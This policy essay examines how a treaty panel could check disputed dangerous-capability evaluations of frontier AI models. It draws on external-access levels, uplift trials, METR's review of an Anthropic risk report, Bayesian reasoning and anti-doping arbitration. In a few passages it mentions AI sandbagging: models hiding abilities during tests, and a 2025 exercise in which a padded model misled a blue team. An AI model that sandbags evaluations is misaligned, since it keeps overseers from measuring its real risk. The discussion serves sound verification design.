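None of these checks is possible if the developer refuses access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make that word more precise. Each level includes everything in the one before:

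| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, control over safety filters | Standing instructions, tools, brief account of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks text, probabilities of its answers | Run settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
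| AL3 | Full view of internal activity and more advanced fine-tuning | Scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies, but practice has often been much worse than AL1. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to fix a failed test, let alone investigate a gap between results.

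Reproducing a disputed score requires items from more than one of these levels. The second laboratory may not need to see inside the model, but it does need the scaffold design and transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues place in AL3. They allow levels to be mixed, and a treaty should list the required items instead of naming one level. A sealed deposit of the weights would keep the disputed version available after the developer releases a newer one.

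A second laboratory may be unable to reproduce a result because the developer's own government has asked the developer not to share the model. On 25 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

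The administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. But if close allies can lose access at short notice, rivals certainly can too.

The security concern is legitimate, since a model that finds unknown flaws could help a foreign government attack systems before their owners fix them. A treaty could give the home state a short, fixed period for repairs, after which the referee must receive the model. An open-ended review would let the home state block reproduction without formally refusing it.

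Access also achieves little if the developer can ignore the second laboratory's findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 outside findings of significant risk and found no specific, proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the share actually ignored could be lower. In a treaty case, both sides should have to answer a failed reproduction in writing by a deadline, and either identify the difference that caused it or agree to a run at the referee laboratory.

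## How should a panel weigh conflicting kinds of evidence?

The two sides can disagree about what a score proves even if every laboratory gets the same one. For instance, a model may answer expert questions well but not help people do the real task. The panel has to decide how much each kind of evidence shows about the ability named in the treaty.

### What each kind can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
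|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the model knows the facts and solves short problems | The tasks may have leaked, or may omit the hard part of the real job |
| Agent task | Whether the model can finish a long piece of work with tools | The practice environment may be easier than a real target |
| Uplift trial | Whether people do a task better with the model than without it | Trials are slow and often small, so they can miss real effects and cover only older models |
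| Expert judgement | How a test result relates to a real route to harm | Experts may misjudge what novices or criminals can do |
| Staff survey | How the model performs across varied daily work | Staff may misjudge the model, and their employer has an interest in the answer |
| Real incident | That someone used the model for harm under real conditions | Investigators may not know how much the model contributed |

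A model's success at a task usually proves more than a failure, because a failure may only mean that evaluators didn't get the most out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they did. They also warn that a model's score on a set of test questions predicts its score on similar questions much better than it predicts real-world performance.

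Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, are closer to the real world but easy to misread. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The group using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, while an earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.61. But the earlier group had four days and the later one had three, so the newer model was not necessarily worse.

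Incidents, unlike benchmarks, happen under real conditions, but nobody controls those conditions. Anthropic discovered a state-sponsored espionage campaign that was partly automated with an AI model. That shows the model was useful to real attackers, but a panel would need the logs to know what it did without the attackers' help. A lack of incidents is even harder to interpret, because it might mean that the model can't do much harm, that few criminals have tried to use it, or that nobody noticed when they did.

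### A laboratory trial that contradicted the benchmarks

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary published by METR (2026). Novices also did much better on such questions with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved biology problems on a computer. Those with AI scored 0.277 on a virology test, compared with 0.051 for those with only the internet. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

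A panel with only these results might conclude that AI could help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the 153-person trial that CSIS cites, examined the practical skills more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, without a teacher or a written protocol. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

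Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers used models without safety filters, so filters don't explain the result. One of the models was o3, which had outscored the virologists on a written test.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, but novices often can't, and the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The second is that the novices may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, people who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

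The trial does not prove that the models were useless. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

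The treaty's wording determines which result matters more. The trial is the more direct evidence under a limit on helping novices produce a virus, but it would not show that o3 stayed within a limit on expert-level advice.

The trial also shows less about newer models than about the ones it tested. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. A state defending a model released in late 2026 could not rely on the trial to show that its model is harmless. The panel could test the old and new models on the same current benchmarks. If the scores were similar, the trial would still be useful evidence about the new model, but if the new model did far better, the trial would mainly show how well novices manage without AI.

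A fresh trial would be better, but it might take too long. The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In the METR commentary, one of the people who ran that trial proposes new trials about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between, but notes that this works only if a release is reasonably reversible. A government cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so a trial that finds a danger six months later would be too late.

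Expert judgement was inaccurate in this case. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks, about five times the true figure. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and the 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting were closest, at 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it would still be unwise to rely on a panel of only virologists to predict what novices can do.

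Before seeing the result of a trial, panel members should write down what they would conclude from each possible outcome. They would then find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant. Parry and colleagues did something similar in the survey, asking forecasters beforehand how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.

### A survey of 16 employees

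In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model, and weaker Anthropic models, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields.

Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to show that Opus 4.6 was unable to do an entry-level researcher's job, because the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of them. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out this ability, and the model scored 0.61. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

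According to Anthropic's system card, 11 of the 16 at first answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. The company contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection about what the model could do. In the end, none of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold.

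METR reviewed this section at Anthropic's invitation, with access to some unpublished material. The result was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It is a different review from the later one about a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR graded each criticism by how much it threatened the conclusion:

| METR's criticism | Grade |
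|---|---|
| The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% | Significant |
| People are often poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
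| Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged staff to rule the ability out | Minor |

The first criticism is the most damaging. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to give the same answer as one who thought the chance was zero, so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

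METR's doubts about self-assessment came from its own experiments. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range may reflect differences between jobs, but its width is still a reason to doubt the survey's accuracy.

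The final count was also wrong. In the original version of its review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as a "no", although that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The correct result was 15 people who considered replacement unlikely and one who had not answered. METR later removed this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

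Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found useful but insufficient. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

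A panel should be willing to find, as METR did, that one side is right for reasons it did not give. METR could do this because it rated the information, the reasoning and its own agreement with the claim separately. With a single overall mark, it would have had to either endorse a poor argument or reject a conclusion it believed. Its review wasn't fully independent, however, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and made no redactions.

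METR's evidence from public use also has limits. Anthropic did not have months of public experience when it released the model, and neither would a panel judging an unreleased model. METR had reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage risk and wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of deployment free of major incidents. Public use is fairly good evidence about an ability that thousands of customers would try to use and talk about, but much weaker evidence about one that a government or company would use in secret.

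METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also recommended looking at earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. Better surveys would help, but a panel should not base most of a case on one. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Webull reported that Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

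### How far a result should change the panel's mind

To estimate how much a test result should change its view, the panel can use the same rule for updating odds that applied to the disputed break-in. The panel needs three numbers: the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability; the chance that the test detects the ability if the model has it (the detection rate); and the chance that the test reports the ability if the model lacks it (the false positive rate).

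In a hypothetical group of 200 models, half have the ability being tested. The test detects it 60% of the time and has a false positive rate of 2%. Of the models with the ability, 60 pass and 40 fail. Of those without it, two pass and 98 fail. So 60 of the 62 models that pass have the ability (97%), as do 40 of the 138 that fail (29%). If the test detected the ability 90% of the time, only ten models with it would fail, and they would make up 9% of the 108 failures.

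The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability before the test | After failing a test that detects 60% | After failing a test that detects 90% | After passing a test that detects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 77% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% | 97% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | 99% |

Passing the weaker test multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 30, while failing it only divides them by about 2.5. The factor of 30 depends on the test's low false positive rate. If leaked answers let 20% of incapable models pass, a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to only 75%.

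The arithmetic is easy, but the parties can dispute all three inputs. To estimate the detection rate, a laboratory could run the test on models known to have the ability, including some whose developers deliberately hid it. The challenger can object that the disputed model might be better at hiding the ability, or that the laboratory put less effort into testing it. The home state might therefore claim a detection rate of 90% and the challenger 60%. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, neither figure may be justified when the ability is beyond anything evaluators have seen before.

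Statisticians can calculate an uplift trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, from the number of participants and how often they succeed. Far fewer people finished the tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected, so their trial had less power than planned. They estimate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a panel starts with even odds between no effect and a doubling, and assumes a 5% false positive rate, a trial that finds no significant effect lowers the probability of a doubling to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. Both figures should be somewhat lower in this case, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The panel can't say whether it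 clears a model until someone has decided how large an effect the treaty prohibits.

Laboratories can estimate the false positive rate by testing models that are known to lack the ability. That estimate is useful only if the tasks are as well protected in the disputed test as they were in the trial runs. The starting probability is the hardest number to agree on. A panel could base it on the abilities of earlier models or on expert forecasts, but the virologists' predictions show how far off a reasonable-looking forecast can be.

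A panel can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model fails two independent tests that each detect an ability 60% of the time when it is present. The probability that the model has the ability then falls from 50% to 14%. If both tests use the same faulty scaffold, the second failure may add no information, leaving the probability at 29%, where it was after the first failure.

The panel should therefore use the calculation to find which input the parties disagree about, and not treat the result as a precise measurement. If the probability stays above 90% for every plausible set of inputs, the parties can stop arguing about the detection rate. If it ranges from 9% to 29%, the panel can ask for a test whose detection rate is easier to establish.

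### Grading evidence in medicine and cancer research

Many medical panels handle similar conflicts with a scheme called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are likely to be biased, disagree with each other, don't directly address the question or are too small to be precise, or if studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing. They can raise the rating of observational studies for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

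The biology trial would start at high, but its final rating would depend on the question. If the question is whether mid-2025 models helped novices complete the three tasks, a panel might lower the rating to moderate because only nine people in the whole trial completed them. If the question is about a model from late 2026, the panel would have to lower the rating by at least one more level because the evidence is indirect.

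GRADE is less suitable for judging whether a model can do something at all. Doctors mostly want to know a treatment's average effect, so a report about one patient is weak evidence. But one verified break-in can prove that a model is capable of breaking in. A panel could use GRADE for claims about how much a model helps people, and rely on the checks for false successes for claims that the model did something itself.

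Working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, separately assess studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals, and research into how a substance affects cells. They then combine the ratings under published rules. For instance, they normally put a substance in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", if the evidence is limited in people and sufficient in animals.

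A panel could assess real-world use, realistic experiments and benchmarks separately, then combine them under rules the parties agreed to before any case arose. For example, a verified success in a realistic environment might be enough by itself to establish that a model crossed the threshold, while a high benchmark score would need support from an uplift trial or an agent task. The parties would still argue about whether an environment was realistic, but neither could change how the evidence was ranked after learning which results favoured it.

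IARC's groups are often misunderstood because they describe the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Processed meat is in Group 1 with tobacco, although smoking causes far more cancer. A treaty body that borrowed the system could give a well-studied, mildly dangerous model a more alarming label than a poorly studied but much more dangerous one, so it would need to report the level of capability separately.

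### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In March 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Much of the public thought one of the two expert bodies had to be incompetent or corrupt.

The agencies disagreed partly because they were judging different things. EFSA was advising on whether the European Union should renew its approval of glyphosate as an active ingredient, so it concentrated on the pure chemical. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, and it gave more weight than EFSA did to studies that found signs of genetic damage from these mixtures.

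The agencies also used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available research, while EFSA had access to unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted to regulators. IARC's supporters could object that outsiders could not check those studies, and EFSA's supporters could reply that ignoring relevant experiments because they are unpublished makes a review less complete.

IARC and EFSA disagreed partly because they read some of the same animal experiments differently. IARC gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose increased. EFSA put more emphasis on direct comparisons between treated and untreated animals, and doubted the relevance of tumours that appeared only at very high doses. People often attribute the disagreement to IARC assessing hazard (whether something can cause cancer under some conditions) while regulators assess risk (how likely it is to do so at realistic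 exposures), but this is only part of the explanation, since EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard.

One panel might examine a model's weights without safeguards, using only published tests, and find that the model can help people make a biological weapon. Another might examine the commercial product, using the developer's confidential records, and find that it can't. The first step in comparing their findings would be to check whether both panels judged the same version, asked about the same kind of user and saw the same records.

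A treaty panel can prevent much of this by agreeing on the exact question before it examines the evidence. It should also give each side's nominated experts the same confidential files. Some disagreement would remain, as it did over the animal experiments. The panel could then ask each group of experts which test result would change its mind, and commission that test if a laboratory could run it in time.

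## What do anti-doping disputes teach about contested laboratory findings?

Arbitrators in sport have to rule on disputed laboratory findings, whereas IARC and EFSA could each keep their own conclusion about glyphosate because no tribunal had to choose between them. When a laboratory reports a banned drug in an athlete's blood or urine and the athlete denies taking it, the arbitrators hear scientists from both sides and decide whether the finding stands. Their published rulings show in detail how athletes challenge laboratory results and which challenges succeed.

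### From a sample to a ruling

The World Anti-Doping Agency writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national agencies build into their own rules. The current version dates from 2021. The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* replaces it on 1 January 2027 but keeps the same basic rules of proof.

A doping control officer takes blood or urine from the athlete and seals it in two containers, the A sample and the B sample. An accredited laboratory tests the A sample. If it reports a banned substance, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample and send a representative to watch. The A sample result proves a violation if the B sample confirms it or if the athlete waives the second test.

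Arbitrators presume that laboratories followed WADA's International Standard for Laboratories. To rebut this, the athlete must prove that the laboratory more likely than not departed from the standard. The athlete must also show that the departure could reasonably have caused the positive result, which is easier to prove than the departure itself. The anti-doping agency then has to prove that the departure did not cause the result.

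The anti-doping agency must prove the violation to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The losing side can usually appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), where three arbitrators can examine the facts and the law afresh.

A treaty could use the same rebuttal rule for a referee laboratory. Suppose the laboratory reports 46% in the invented case, and the home state proves that the laboratory left web search on, contrary to the protocol. Web search could reasonably have raised the score, so the challenger would have to show that it didn't. The logs might show that the model searched on only two of the 100 tasks. Even if the panel counted both as failures, the score would be 44%, still above the 42.1% decision limit for the named test. The presumption suits a laboratory that both sides accept,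 but not the challenger's own, because the challenger's government has an interest in a high score.

Some athletes argue that a breach of the rules was so "fundamental" that the finding must be thrown out, whether or not the breach affected it. A new comment in the 2027 Code rules out this argument unless the athlete can show that the breach could reasonably have caused the finding. Another addition excludes lie-detector results as scientific evidence. A revised laboratory standard takes effect on the same day as the Code, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*.

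### Growth hormone limits that WADA could not defend

In January 2011, the Estonian cross-country skier Andrus Veerpalu gave a blood sample that tested positive for growth hormone. The body makes this hormone naturally, and its level in the blood can vary 500-fold within a day, so a high level does not prove doping. The test instead measures the ratio of one form of the hormone to the others. The injected drug contains only that form, so it raises the ratio. Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits, and a violation requires it to exceed each kit's decision limit in both the A and B samples.

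These limits had to separate doped athletes from clean ones with naturally high ratios. WADA aimed to set them so that only one in 10,000 results from clean athletes would exceed them.

In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, published in March 2013, the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted the test but not the limits WADA had set for calling a result positive. WADA had found higher ratios among African athletes and, to be cautious, had based the limits on them, which left only 45 samples for one kit and 48 for the other. The arbitrators also could not tell which suspicious results WADA had left out of its studies, or why. Witnesses had told them that the calculations used one type of statistical curve. The ski federation explained only later, in reply to written questions, that WADA had used a different curve when it checked the limits against new data.

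With so few samples, the choice of curve matters a great deal. Among 45 clean athletes, the expected number above the one-in-10,000 point is 0.0045, so WADA could not observe that point and had to extend a curve far beyond its data. The arbitrators thought that keeping the original curve in the later studies would have given significantly higher limits. They cleared Veerpalu because the federation had failed to prove the published limits right, though they did not conclude that the limits were wrong.

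A treaty body would have the same difficulty when it estimates how often a test wrongly flags a model that lacks the ability. If it tested 45 such models and flagged none, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. The body would need 59 models without a false alarm to promise a rate below 5%, and about 30,000 to promise one below 1 in 10,000. There are far fewer independently trained models than that, so drafters should not promise such a low rate unless they can justify it another way.

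Accreditation would not have revealed the problem with WADA's decision limits. As the arbitrators pointed out, accreditation bodies assess whether a laboratory can carry out the procedure and do not evaluate the limits. A treaty that sets AI capability thresholds needs a separate review of those thresholds, with the data, exclusions and calculations on record before the first dispute.

### The revised limits

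Owen reports in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* that routine growth hormone testing stopped for more than a year after the ruling. Statisticians in Montreal and Paris then analysed 21,943 measurements from accredited laboratories. They described which results they had excluded, and their joint paper passed peer review. The limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81, and the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87.

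| | Kit 1, A sample | Kit 2, A sample | Kit 1, B sample | Kit 2, B sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 limits | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| 2014 limits | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu (cleared) | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz (banned) | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka (banned) | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 |

All four of Veerpalu's results exceed the new limits as well. With the later study in evidence, he might well have lost.

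Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, had won before a German tribunal because the agency had not documented the limits well enough. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned that decision in *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz*. The arbitrators treated the limits as evidence, not as rules, and asked the experts to judge his ratios without them. Six experts for the agency considered the ratios clearly abnormal. Sinkewitz's experts replied that there was too little data to exclude a false positive. The arbitrators preferred the agency's experts, who had long experience of doping analysis, and found support in the new study.

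The arbitrators distinguished Veerpalu's case from Sinkewitz's by calling it borderline, which is only partly convincing. Veerpalu's A-sample results were higher than Sinkewitz's with both kits, and only his last result, 2.00, was near a limit. The award also swapped the two kits' limits here and compared that 2.00 with 1.81 instead of 1.68, which made it look 10% above the limit when it was 19% above.

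Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier, had twice won his case in Finland based on the Veerpalu ruling. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), the arbitrators found that the new study had answered the earlier criticisms. Lallukka objected that limits from 2014 could not apply to blood from 2011. The arbitrators replied that the prohibition on retroactive rules does not cover evidence, and that his test results exceeded both sets of limits anyway. He received a two-year ban, according to the Associated Press's *WADA says HGH test validated by skier's ban* (2014), but kept his competition results from the time he was allowed to compete.

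The distinction between rules and evidence matters for a treaty too. If the treaty defines the threshold as an ability, the panel can use a later study of the test's reliability to judge an older result. If the treaty defines it as a score, applying a new limit to that result would change the law after the developer had acted. But treating limits as evidence makes rulings less predictable. Diathesopoulou points out in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka* that arbitrators who follow the Sinkewitz ruling could find doping even when a ratio is below the limit, if the experts persuade them.

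WADA also made its limits harder to challenge. Since 2015, arbitrators have presumed that its approved methods and decision limits are scientifically valid. An athlete who wants to contest this must first notify WADA, which can join the case and have CAS appoint a scientific expert. At first the presumption required both consultation with scientists and peer review, but under the current text either is enough. Diathesopoulou doubts that athletes can overcome the presumption without the laboratories and money that WADA has. Many states could overcome a similar presumption in a treaty, since they have their own laboratories. The treaty should still require both consultation and peer review before the presumption applies, because Veerpalu won partly by exposing calculations that no outsider had checked.

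The requirement that both samples exceed the limit is worth copying only if governments want strong protection for the accused. If a model's true score on the named test is 46% and single runs vary by 2.8 points, two runs would both exceed the single-run limit of 44.6% only about 48% of the time. Their average would exceed its own limit of 43.3% about 92% of the time. But the two-run rule cuts the chance of wrongly flagging a model at exactly 40% from 5% to 0.25%.

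### One test discarded, another upheld

Floyd Landis, an American cyclist, won the 2006 Tour de France and then tested positive for synthetic testosterone. The evidence came from two tests at a Paris laboratory. A screening test compared testosterone with epitestosterone, a related hormone, and found a ratio above 4 to 1. A more precise test looked for the mix of carbon atoms that distinguishes synthetic testosterone from the body's own. In its charge letter, the US Anti-Doping Agency called the carbon result conclusive and said the ratio corroborated it (quoted in the arbitration award, USADA 2007).

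The first panel dismissed the charge based on the ratio because the laboratory had not followed the standard, but it upheld the charge based on the carbon test. Both rulings appear in the American Arbitration Association's *AAA 2006 No. 30 190 00847 06 USADA vs Floyd Landis*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2007) reported that the vote was 2–1, with Christopher Campbell dissenting. Landis lost his title and received a two-year ban, and CAS dismissed his appeal in 2008.

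A treaty panel should also rule on each test separately. If a laboratory reports a 46% benchmark score and a successful attack on a hardened system, a grading fault in the benchmark does not cast doubt on the attack. But two results from the same laboratory may share a weakness. Landis's lawyers, for example, had found gaps and deletions in the laboratory's records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel strips Landis of his Tour de France title*, the majority accepted that many of the errors had occurred but found that none of them individually invalidated the carbon result.

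That reasoning can leave out the combined effect of many small errors. If a report contains ten independent errors, each with a 5% chance of having produced a false result, the chance that at least one did so is about 40%.

A panel that considered the ten errors one at a time could dismiss them all and still rely on a doubtful result. The Code's wording encourages this approach, because the test is whether "a departure" could have caused the finding. A treaty could instead make the test whether the departures together could have caused it.

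When experts contradicted each other, the majority repeatedly sided with the agency's witnesses, three of whom directed WADA-accredited laboratories. They probably knew the methods best, but they also belonged to the system whose work was being challenged. In the Sinkewitz case, the arbitrators dismissed a similar worry because the experts had international reputations to protect. That argument is weak reassurance in AI evaluation, where many of the people who understand a test work for developers or governments.

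The arbitrators in Lallukka's case said their role was to check whether each expert's opinion rested on sound facts and whether the conclusion followed from them, not to repeat the calculations. Lawyers can do little more. A panel of evaluators could repeat the calculations, and would be more likely to notice an error such as the swapped limits.

### When experts read the same image differently

In January 2023, Peter Bol, an Australian 800-metre runner, learned that his A sample had tested positive for synthetic EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. Athletics Australia suspended him, as the Code requires. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter*, the B sample then came back as an "atypical finding", which did not confirm the first result.

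In this test, the laboratory separates proteins on a gel, and analysts judge from an image whether the pattern of bands includes the synthetic form. Because this takes judgement, the laboratory must get a second opinion from one of WADA's EPO specialists before it reports a positive or atypical result, so an outside specialist had already reviewed the result from Bol's A sample.

Peter Bol's suspension ended in February, but the investigation continued because an atypical finding is not a negative one, as the Sport Integrity Commission Te Kahu Raunui's *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* (2023) explains. His lawyers argued that Sport Integrity Australia had been wrong to conclude that his urine contained synthetic EPO. After further analysis, experts disagreed about how to read the images, and in August the agency decided not to pursue a violation. Bol said he had been exonerated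 and that the result was a false positive, in comments quoted in the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Peter Bol WA Olympian exonerated after Sport Integrity Australia drops investigation*. The agency's decision supports the narrower conclusion that it could not establish a violation from that sample.

Human graders of a treaty test could disagree in the same way. A second grader who knows the first one's verdict may defer to it, so the laboratory should have them grade independently. It should also keep the first result confidential until the repeat test is complete. News of Bol's A sample leaked, so the public knew of the accusation before anyone had tested the B sample.

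### Inferring doping from a pattern

Agencies can also prove doping without finding a banned substance. The Athlete Biological Passport records an athlete's blood or urine measurements over several years. The blood measurements include haemoglobin and the share of young red blood cells. A statistical model uses the athlete's earlier results to predict a normal range for the next one. If a result or sequence is abnormal, an expert who does not know the athlete's name reviews it, and suspicious cases go to a panel of three experts. The case proceeds only if all three consider doping likely. The athlete can then offer an explanation, such as illness or training at altitude, and the experts reconsider. WADA lists conclusions drawn from these profiles as a reliable means of proving a violation.

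A treaty body could keep a similar record for each family of models. Suppose earlier models with comparable programming scores got between 40% and 55% on the treaty's hacking test, and the disputed model got 31%. That would be a good reason to check for sandbagging, but not proof of it, because the developer might have removed hacking material from the training data. In the 2025 sandbagging exercise, the blue team made this kind of inference about Yew, the small model padded to look large, and was confident but wrong.

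The athlete biological passport works because an adult's blood chemistry is fairly stable and well understood. Developers change their training methods with almost every model, so the range predicted for a new model would be wider and less reliable. The passport's review procedure may be more useful than its statistics. Anonymous review is a sensible precaution when the experts come from rival states, and so is letting the developer explain before the experts reach a final opinion.

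### Samples that laboratories test years later

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored all samples from the summer Games since 2004, according to *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results* (2021). Laboratories can retest them for drugs that the original tests missed. They had eight years to retest samples from the 2012 London Games, and have ten years for samples collected since 2015.

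The IOC carried out 4,800 tests around the 2008 Beijing Games and later selected 1,053 samples for reanalysis (IOC, 2017). By August 2017 the reanalysis had led to 65 cases, according to the German Sport University Cologne, or about one for every 16 retested samples. That rate does not show how common doping was, because the IOC did not choose all the samples at random.

The International Testing Agency (2022), which took over the programme, reports 73 violations for London and attributes most of them to better science. The IOC withdrew 31 medals but reallocated 46, because disqualifying a winner can move several athletes up. Most of the reallocated medals were in weightlifting (22) and athletics (18).

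A sealed deposit of a model's weights would serve the same purpose and in some ways work better, because a laboratory can run the same weights any number of times, while each test uses up some of a blood sample. However, weights are more dangerous to store than urine samples. If stolen, they could give a criminal group the very ability the treaty restricts, so storing them for ten years would require ten years of expensive security.

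### Where the comparison fails

Retesting a weightlifter's 2012 urine sample can correct a mistake about 2012, because the steroid was either in the urine or not, whatever the laboratory could detect at the time. A model's ability, however, depends partly on how hard people try to bring it out. If evaluators in 2030 use better tools to get 60% from weights that scored 31% in 2026, the original finding could still have been right about what the attacker named in the treaty could do in 2026. Treaty rules for reopening a case would need to distinguish an ability that evaluators missed from one that only later tools made available.

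The two-sample system is also a weaker check than it may seem, because the same laboratory can analyse both samples, as the Cologne laboratory did for Veerpalu and the Lausanne laboratory did for Sinkewitz. Analysing the B sample can reveal a mix-up or a careless measurement, but a fault in the laboratory's method could affect both results. The second analysis therefore tests repeatability more than reproducibility, and it does not replace a repeat at a referee laboratory.

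WADA accredits the laboratories and approves the decision limits, and in Lallukka's case it also brought the appeal. Athletes have little choice but to accept one body holding all these roles, which rival states would want to keep separate. In a treaty dispute, the body that set the decision limit should not also argue for one side.

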